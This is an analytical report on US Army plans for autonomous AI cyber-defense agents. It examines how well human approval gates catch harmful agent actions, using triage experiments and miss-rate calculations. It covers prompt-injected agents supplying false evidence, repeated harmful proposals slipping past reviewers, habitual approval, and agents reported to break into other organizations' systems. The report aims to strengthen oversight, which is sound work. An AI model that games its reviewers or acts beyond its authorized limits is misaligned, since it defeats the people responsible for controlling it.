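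No test results seem to have followed. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the head of the Pentagon's generative AI task force said in November that another agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The article does not say whether the faster work was as accurate, and in the Oak Ridge test with Navy analysts, faster tools produced worse records.

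### What "human in the loop" covers

Eubank said in October that all work was "safeguarded" with a human in the loop. Officials have described several planned and current arrangements that could fit this phrase.

| Arrangement | When a person decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before the action | The approval gates in SOAR software |
| Review between tasks | After one task and before the next | Task Force Lexington's checks |
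| Limits set in advance | Before the agent starts | Griffin's confidence thresholds |
| Stopping or reversing | During or after the action | Griffin's kill switch and undo function |

Only the first is an approval gate in the sense used here. Review between tasks works well for an agent that searches logs and reports its findings, because a mistake in the report does no harm until somebody acts on it. It is weaker for an agent that can disconnect computers, because the reviewer would learn of a mistake only after the computers had gone offline.

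Task Force Lexington's agents appear to do mostly the first kind of work, although Eubank says the command uses AI to attack networks as well as to defend them. He said in August that "humans are all responsible for risk," which makes people accountable for decisions but doesn't establish whether someone reviews each action beforehand. Pugh has described Griffin's response as acting within "prescribed parameters of a human operator, or even in conjunction with that." The "prescribed parameters" are limits set in advance, while "in conjunction with" could mean that an operator must approve actions before they happen.

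Soldiers' work is also changing where no AI agent acts alone. The Army's intrusion data goes to a platform called Gabriel Nimbus, to which the command has added AI tools. In *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), Captain Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, says the tools move a soldier from digging through data to "assessing an already-identified threat" and deciding how to intercept it, and let one analyst do the work of many. This saves time, but the soldier sees the AI system's conclusion first, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that this makes people more likely to agree with it.

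### How far officials would go

Wanda Jones-Heath, principal cyber adviser to the Department of the Air Force, takes the strictest position, telling a conference in October that "the human must always make a decision," according to MeriTalk. In her view, AI can gather and present information, but operators have to keep practicing without it or they will lose their skills.

Her rule would be hard to follow if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once, the scenario that prompted Project Griffin. Yan's participants took about eight seconds to answer a simple prompt about email or travel. At that speed, one person would need more than two hours to answer 1,000 prompts, and decisions about military servers should take longer. More operators could share the work. One decision could also cover many similar attacks, but then people would no longer judge each action separately.

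Brian Hermann runs cyber acquisition programs at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which operates much of the military's shared network. He told a conference in June that the military's automation cannot always depend on a person's approval and that it needs AI tools that make some defensive decisions in real time. He would like to automate 75% to 80% of a defensive operator's daily work so that staff can concentrate on harder cases. But MeriTalk also reports that he thinks the department is not ready to do this at scale. He worries that adversaries could hijack the AI or poison it by corrupting the data it learns from.

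Hermann's route to autonomy starts with people reviewing response rules that an AI system has written. Later, operators might let some new rules take effect immediately. Unlike approval of a single action, approval of a rule covers every case the rule will ever match, so the reviewer has good reason to spend an hour on it instead of a few seconds. But a mistake would repeat until somebody noticed.

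Army leaders expect to loosen limits on AI agents gradually. Eubank describes turning what people have learned about operating networks into written guardrails, then asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time." Pugh says the Army "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," because adversaries will use it anyway. In its 2025 roadmap, the command expected semi-autonomous agents by 2033, but a year later the Army was already asking companies for an autonomous system. Eubank has nevertheless called it an open question whether people are "ready to let the agent actually take action."

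In April 2026, the Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon to discuss a fictional cyberwar in the Indo-Pacific. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that Eubank wanted a "risk acceptance continuum" afterward, and that Pugh suggested the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. The participants discussed proposals but did not simulate the attacks in detail, so the exercise did not test whether agents would have defended the network better.

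The case for more autonomy in wartime is easier to judge with the reasoning that Chowdhury and Tanvir applied to alerts. If *p* is the probability that the activity is an attack, *D* the damage from leaving a real attack alone and *W* the damage from acting against harmless activity, the agent should act when:

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

For an ordinary laptop, *D* might be ten times *W*, which gives the same 9% threshold as in the simulation. For a server that a unit depends on, *W* might equal *D*, which raises the threshold to 50%. In a war, an unanswered attack would do more damage and a larger share of suspicious activity would be hostile, which both favor acting sooner. But wrongly cutting off a server during an operation would also do more harm than in peacetime. If *W* and *D* both doubled, the threshold would stay the same. The adversary would also have more reason to trick an agent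 into disconnecting the Army's own machines.

The officials share this last concern. After several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems, Wayne Sok, the product manager for the Army's defensive cyber tools, warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." Hermann and Sok both treat this danger as a reason to secure the agents. It is also a reason to keep a person involved, but only if that person can see evidence the attacker has not influenced.

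### Which rules require approval

The Defense Department's best-known rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but not that a person approve every action. The January 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so unless the department has since changed this, the directive does not apply to an agent that isolates a server.

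MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a newer instruction, effective September 8, 2026, that requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. The instruction covers scripts as well as programs, so it might apply to a response playbook that an AI system has written. It does not appear to cover an agent's decision to run the playbook against a particular computer.

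The requirement for a person in the loop on the Army's network therefore seems to come from the command's own policy, which its leaders can change and intend to relax. Nonpublic orders may impose further limits. Pugh acknowledges that autonomous responses raise "different levels of policy and legal questions," and the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that the April exercise examined policy gaps that might slow the adoption of AI. The Army thus sees some of the missing rules as obstacles to using agents, though new rules could also limit agents more firmly.

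### Fatigue among government operators

Researchers have studied strain among US government cyber operators, though not among people supervising AI agents. Dykstra and Paul's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey* (2018), developed at the US National Security Agency, asks operators about their fatigue, frustration and mental workload before and after an operation. Comparing the answers shows how the operation affected them, which a single questionnaire at the end of a shift would not.

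The survey is limited as evidence about approval because it relies on operators' reports of how they feel. Tired people can still make good decisions, and people who feel fine may have stopped checking properly. The operators were also doing the work themselves, which may be more tiring than approving an agent's proposals but gives them more reason to pay attention. The survey would be most useful alongside a count of mistakes, which would show whether operators who report more fatigue also miss more.

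Jones-Heath said in October that cyber staff face significant pressure and need chances to decompress without fear of penalty. Agents might relieve some of that pressure by taking over routine work. But they might also replace varied investigations with a steady stream of decisions. Neither the Army nor the Air Force has published evidence on which effect is larger.

### The figures that are missing

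Anyone trying to judge how well soldiers check these agents would need several figures that the Army does not appear to have published:

- How many agent actions each operator reviews in a shift, and how many of those need approval beforehand.
- How long operators spend on each decision.
- How many proposals they refuse, and how many expire without an answer.
- How many approved actions turn out to be wrong, and how many refused ones would have been right.
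- How often Panoptic Junction and the agents flag harmless activity.

The Army has reasons to keep some of this secret, because an adversary could exploit knowing that operators rarely refuse a certain kind of proposal or that requests expire at night. Publishing a miss rate from a test network would reveal less, particularly if the Army left out the kinds of attack.

The Army should at least be able to collect the figures. IRON has to keep a complete record of its actions, so it would be a small change to also record when a person received each proposal, when they answered it and the reason for their decision. Public descriptions of the solicitation mention the record of actions but not a record of operators' decisions.

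## What the cases predict for a military approval gate

The Army has published no record of how its operators answer AI agents' proposals, so any forecast has to be based on people doing similar work. The table lists the cases with a number or a clear outcome, ordered roughly from least to most like an approval gate. The safe default is the answer a doubtful reviewer could give with little downside.

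| Case | Task | Reviewers | How rare the harmful item was | Safe default | What the case measured | Closeness to a military gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawyer and Hancock | Pick out harmful emails | 30 people | 1%, 5% or 20% | Flag the email | More attacks succeeded at 1% | Distant |
| Layman and Roden | Judge sign-in alerts | 51 people, mostly students | 14% or 50% | Escalate | Mean miss rates of 31% and 22% | Distant |
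| Rosso and colleagues | Find planted attacks | 124 students in 63 groups | Two attacks among all the alerts | Report it | 70% missed with default rules, 53% with fewer | Distant |
| Yang and colleagues | Watch a live network | Nine-member SOC | 0.01% of alerts | Investigate | Four of 11 attacks set off no network alert | Real network, but few approvals |
| Target and the HSE | Respond to alarms during a breach | Security staff | Unknown | Investigate | No rate; correct alarms went unheeded for days | Real damage, but no request to approve |
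| Moosmann and colleagues | Judge cases and explain why | 12 full-time analysts | Two of six cases | Escalate | 60 of 72 verdicts right, 22 of them with a valid reason | Working analysts, different decision |
| Kersten and colleagues, 2023 | Classify alerts | Ten junior analysts | 11% of alerts | Escalate | 34% of attack alerts missed, or 11% with a set procedure | Working analysts, different decision |
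| Bridges and colleagues | Investigate with SOAR software | 24 people, 21 from Navy centers | Varied by task | Escalate | No tool slower, four with fewer window switches, all six with worse tickets | Right people, different decision |
| Anthropic's test | Allow or block dangerous commands | Testers | Not published | Block | 14% of dangerous commands blocked | Similar decision, different people |
| Yan | Allow or refuse an AI assistant's actions | 113 people outside the software industry | 39% of actions | Refuse | 40% of overreach approved by people who saw every action | Similar decision, different people |

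None of these cases involved trained military operators approving or refusing an agent's containment actions. The Navy analysts investigated attacks but did not have to spot bad proposals. Yan's volunteers responded to proposals about email and travel, and a far larger share of those proposals were harmful than a working agent would produce.

The best estimate of working analysts' miss rate comes from a 2023 experiment by Kersten and colleagues at the Dutch center where they later watched interns think aloud. Ten junior analysts each classified 80 alerts from a pool of 200. The researchers scored the answers on 50 of the 200 alerts, including all 22 from staged attacks, against a senior analyst's verdicts. The five analysts who worked as usual missed attack alerts in 15 of 44 classifications (34%), and the five who followed the four-step procedure missed them in five of 44 (11%). Each group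 classified harmless alerts correctly 53 times out of 56.

These figures are imprecise. A simple 95% interval for the 34% runs from about 22% to 49%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same analysts and attacks are counted more than once. The researchers also gave the procedure to the first five recruits and used the next five for comparison, instead of assigning people at random. All the staged attacks involved malware.

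### Repeated attempts

An adversary who can influence an agent may not need to fool the operator every time. If a reviewer misses each harmful proposal with probability *m*, and the adversary gets *k* attempts, the probability that at least one passes is:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

Here are the results for four of the miss rates in the experiments.

| Miss rate per attempt | Source | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
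|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Layman and Roden, median with 86% false alarms | 36% | 78% |
| 22% | Layman and Roden, mean with 50% false alarms | 53% | 92% |
| 31% | Layman and Roden, mean with 86% false alarms | 67% | 98% |
| 34% | Kersten and colleagues, without the procedure | 71% | 98% |

A reviewer who catches 86% of harmful proposals would do well by the standards of these experiments, but would still approve at least one of three harmful proposals more than a third of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the reviewer would have to miss fewer than 1.7% of harmful proposals. No group's average miss rate came close to that.

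The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally hard to catch. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so the result could be too high or too low.

The real chance would be lower if the same operator judged every attempt. Suppose half of a command's operators miss 2% of harmful proposals and the other half miss 60%, an average of 31%. If one randomly chosen operator judges all three attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 50% rather than the formula's 67%, because a careful operator will probably stop all three. The chance would also be lower if the first refusal led somebody to investigate the agent and shut it down.

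The real chance would be higher if the adversary learned from refusals and wrote a more convincing proposal each time. It would also be higher if operators became less careful during a session, as the Anthropic testers seem to have done when their block rate fell from 17% to 5%. An adversary who could delay an attempt until late in a shift would then face a weaker gate than average.

The formula's miss rates also come from people who failed to recognize attacks, but it applies them to people approving bad responses. It shows how quickly moderate miss rates add up but does not forecast how often soldiers would approve a harmful action.

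### Time to review 200 proposals

Layman and Roden's participants spent 21 seconds on each alert in the group with more false alarms. At that pace, an operator would need 70 minutes of uninterrupted work to answer 200 proposals. The participants had everything they needed on one page and a guide to consult. An operator who had to check the evidence independently would need much longer. After consulting senior analysts, Kersten and colleagues expected an alert to take about ten minutes. At that rate, 200 proposals would take 33 hours, or more than four eight-hour shifts.

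Roughly, the 70-minute figure covers reading an agent's case and the 33-hour figure covers checking it. A command that plans its staffing around the shorter figure is in effect deciding that operators will mostly take the agent's evidence on trust.

### What operators are likely to do

The best-supported prediction is that individual approvers will differ widely in performance. In each of Layman and Roden's groups, the weakest participant caught about 30% of the real alerts and the strongest caught all of them. If everyone in the 50% group had the same ability, luck on 25 real alerts would produce a standard deviation of about eight percentage points in their catch rates, but Layman and Roden found 19 points. Luck would therefore account for only about a fifth of the variance.

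Among the five Dutch analysts who worked as usual, the share of attack alerts caught ranged from three of eight to eight of nine. A joint test found no significant differences between analysts, but with only 20 scored answers from each, it could easily have missed real ones. Seniority may not help a command identify careful reviewers, since more experienced participants in the Navy study did not produce more complete tickets. A single average for an approval gate would be a poor guide to how well the reviewer on duty performs.

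The prediction that review slows as volume grows is also well supported for total time, but it is less certain that each proposal takes longer to review. Layman and Roden's participants took 37% longer per alert when more of the alerts were false. However, both groups judged the same number of alerts, so the experiment did not test the effect of volume, and the mistake in assigning participants may explain part of the difference. Older alarm experiments that Layman and Roden cite found slower responses to unreliable systems too, because operators spent time checking whether each alarm was right.

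An agent that is usually right might instead make operators faster, and they might also stop judging proposals individually. Layman and Roden cite two studies in which operators who lacked the information to confirm an alarm tended to obey all alarms or ignore all of them, which saved time but made them less accurate. At a gate, this would mean approving or refusing every proposal.

Operators are also unlikely to correct quick answers later. Participants in Layman and Roden's experiment could reopen any alert and change their response, but only four did, and they changed ten of 2,704 recorded answers. Staffing will slow some decisions too. Yang and colleagues found that attacks at NCSA began fairly evenly across the week, with slightly more on Saturdays, but the center discovered the fewest on Sundays and the most on Mondays.

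The evidence that operators will make correct decisions without sound reasons comes from fewer people, but they were working analysts. Moosmann's 12 analysts gave valid explanations for only 22 of 60 correct verdicts. The 2023 Dutch experiment shows how a poor reason can work for a long time and then fail. One analyst dismissed an alert about traffic to a botnet's control server because the connection contained ten packets, below a minimum of 50. The center had no such minimum for that kind of alert. Kersten and colleagues later learned that analysts used 50 as a cutoff for password-guessing attacks, and this analyst had apparently applied it to everything.

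In another case, the alert relied on a JA3 hash, a fingerprint of how a program sets up an encrypted connection. Harmless and malicious programs can share a hash, so these alerts are often false. Two analysts dismissed one that came from a real attack. Analysts following the procedure escalated it after finding a related alert about the same attacker, even though one of them remarked that JA3 "is never interesting for us." An approver who has learned that an agent's isolation requests are always fine could similarly approve a bad one without checking further evidence.

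Of these predictions, the one that people will approve out of habit when most proposals are right has the weakest support, although it worries people most. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts by one Anthropic count and 97% by a later one, but careful users might have approved as many. The falling block rate in Anthropic's test is more direct evidence, though the company had a product to promote. Yan's results point slightly the other way, since people who saw fewer harmless prompts approved slightly more of the overreach.

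The best reason to expect the habit comes from experiments in which operators obeyed an alarm about as often as researchers said it was right. Layman and Roden note that this held whether or not the task was safety-critical, so higher stakes might not prevent the habit at a military gate. If operators treated an agent that is right 99% of the time the same way, they would approve about 99% of its proposals. Nearly every bad action would pass unless the few refusals fell mostly on the harmful ones. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested only alarms, at reliabilities of 25% to 75%.

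### Where the comparison breaks down

These predictions apply to the approval gate only if approval resembles triage in the ways that affect mistakes. The most important difference is the safe default. A triage analyst who is unsure about an alert can escalate it, which takes up a colleague's time. Tsegai and colleagues built this default into the instructions for their AI triage system. They told the agent that makes the final decision that closing an alert might end human review, while escalating it would bring in an analyst. The agent could close an alert only if it had evidence that the activity was harmless or if the alert contained no suspicious signs, so a search that found nothing was not enough to close a suspicious alert.

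An approver has no equally safe answer, because approving may disconnect a healthy server and refusing may let an attack proceed. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions and two are harmful. If operators refused as freely as Layman and Roden's 86% group escalated, they would stop 1.4 of the two harmful actions on average but also refuse about 46 sound ones. At the error rates of the Dutch analysts working as usual, they would stop 1.3 harmful actions and refuse about 11 sound ones. During an attack, commanders would not tolerate 46 mistaken refusals for long, so operators would probably refuse less often, and their miss rate would rise above the figures in the experiments.

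This does not apply to every action. When a unit depends on a server, refusing to shut it down may be safer, because a suspected intruder may do less damage in ten minutes than an unnecessary shutdown would. A gate could also offer a third choice, such as a temporary block that expires unless somebody renews it, as NCSA's automatic blocks do. For actions that are easy to reverse, this would make a mistaken approval less harmful, closer to a needless escalation in a security operations center.

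The source of the evidence matters as much as the default. In the alert experiments, the attackers did not write the notes that the reviewers read. The sign-in data that Layman and Roden's participants saw was accurate, and the Dutch analysts could open logs from the center's own sensors. If a prompt injection has taken over an agent, the agent may both propose the harmful action and supply the evidence for it, so the operator would be judging the attacker's account of the situation. The experiments did not test people under those conditions, but there is little reason to expect them to do better.

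The analysts who got the JA3 case right found a second alert that was independent of the first. This suggests it would help an operator to check one fact that the agent did not provide, such as the sensor's own record of the connection. This takes time, and the record may be incomplete. At NCSA, the monitoring software combined many scans into one alert and left out the list of targets. Yang and colleagues could identify the victim from the alert in only about half of the 14.4 million cases. They recovered many of the rest from connection logs, which the center can keep for only two years.

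Training and accountability are reasons to expect better performance from military operators. Most participants in the student experiments had nothing to lose, while a soldier who approves a harmful action may have to answer for it. But training alone was not enough for the Dutch analysts. Kersten and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a two-week course with eight classes, followed by practice on real alerts with feedback from a senior analyst. The analysts in the 2023 comparison group also had the center's standard training and still missed a third of the attack alerts.

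Accountability can also distort decisions. Analysts who feared looking incompetent told Alahmadi and colleagues that they forwarded doubtful alerts to customers. An approver under similar pressure might choose the option that would be easier to defend if it proved wrong, which could be approving the system's recommendation.

Rotation reduces the benefit of training, and Bridges and colleagues report high turnover at military centers. Student analysts at the Dutch center leave after four to six months, so its miss rates may apply to a unit with many newcomers. Newcomers also lack knowledge of the particular network, which is what helped people most in Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's 2015 experiment. An approver who does not know that a server supports a logistics system is unlikely to recognize that isolating it would be a mistake.

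An adversary can also add to the volume of proposals, so a gate that works on an ordinary day may fail during an attack.

The cases are more useful as a warning about military approval than as a way to predict its miss rate. The differences between individuals and the lack of sound reasons for their decisions seem to come from how people judge technical evidence, so both should appear at a military gate. The miss rates depend on the default, the evidence and the share of harmful items, all of which would be different there. Most of those differences would probably make the approver's job harder, though accountability and a small number of well-prepared decisions could make it easier.

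### Better evidence displays

A clearer prompt might prevent many mistakes. The best support for this is the Dutch procedure, which prompted analysts to consider four kinds of evidence. Analysts who used it had a miss rate of 11%, compared with 34% for those who did not, and they did no worse on harmless alerts. Even so, an 11% miss rate would give an adversary about a 30% chance of getting at least one of three harmful proposals through.

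The procedure can also make people too cautious. One analyst escalated a harmless scan because a single step lacked evidence, although almost every other step pointed to a false alarm. At a military approval gate, an approver who reasoned the same way would delay a sound action because one step lacked evidence.

The other evidence for displays is weaker. Chowdhury and Tanvir corrected a detector's confidence scores and lowered the threshold for escalation, which cut missed attacks by about 90%. But they used one set of recorded traffic and simulated analysts who could only escalate or close a case. Real analysts can also delay a decision or investigate part of a case, and they might ignore the score.

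Richer displays also need data that a military site may struggle to obtain. The SOAR tools in the Navy study used an average of 22.8 megabytes per investigation, though the amount varied widely between tools. At that rate, 200 investigations would take about 4.6 gigabytes, a lot for a ship with a poor connection. Bridges and colleagues also warn that users get confused when playbooks put the same data in different places. They recommend refining the layout with the people who will use it.

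None of this would protect against a compromised agent that fills in the display. A well-organized false case may be more convincing than a messy one, so at least some of the evidence should come from a source the agent cannot edit.

### Fewer gates, kept for irreversible actions

Removing routine prompts would let operators spend more time on the important ones. If only ten of the 200 proposals were hard to reverse, an operator could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 100 minutes, not much longer than skimming all 200 would take. This is the strongest argument for fewer gates, and it holds whether or not operators are tired.

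Research on whether fewer interruptions make people more careful is mixed. In an experiment by Rosso and colleagues, student groups found the harder planted attack 55% of the time with fewer rules and 28% of the time with the default rules. But Yan's automated review cut prompts from 18 to 10 without improving decisions. The results may differ because only Rosso's students were short of time. If so, cutting prompts should help most at a gate where approvers are overloaded.

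Requiring approval for fewer actions also moves the risk to whatever decides which actions need it. The best existing AI approach that Tsegai and colleagues tested sent analysts only one harmless alert in 135, but it also closed 91 attack alerts that no analyst would have seen. An agent should therefore not decide whether its own action is reversible. A fixed list, such as one that always requires approval for actions on certain servers, would be harder to manipulate.

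Reversible actions can still do serious harm, since undoing one does not restore the time a unit lost. An adversary could also cause damage by tricking an agent into taking many small, reversible actions at once. Limits on the number of automatic actions would help, because exceeding a limit could trigger a review by a person who sees the whole pattern.

### Planted test proposals

A command could slip harmful proposals into the queue and count how many its operators approve. Here too, the evidence supports some uses of this test better than others.

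Planted items can identify people who are not reading. Only one of Layman and Roden's 52 participants failed a check of this kind, yet the others missed 22% or 31% of real alerts on average, depending on their group. Most of the misses came from people who had read the alerts and judged them wrongly, so an obvious planted item would have caught almost none of them.

Harder tests might also train operators. In the experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who had practiced on more real threats later judged alerts better. Planted proposals could give operators examples they hardly ever see in ordinary work, along with immediate feedback, which Layman and Roden note is missing from real security work. But nobody in these studies tested whether the benefit lasts in a queue where harmful items are rare.

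Tests work best for comparing designs. Rosso and colleagues developed their method to see whether a small change in a center's settings would measurably change its analysts' results, and it did for one of the two attacks. A command could use the method to compare two prompt designs, or a long list of gates with a short one, before relying on either.

Measuring each operator's miss rate would take longer. With 25 test proposals and a true miss rate of 22%, an operator's measured rate could easily be 16 points too high or too low. A more precise figure could take most of a year to collect, and some operators would have left the role by then. The software would also have to block approved test actions before they reached the network. Operators might then notice that some approvals never took effect and learn to recognize the tests.
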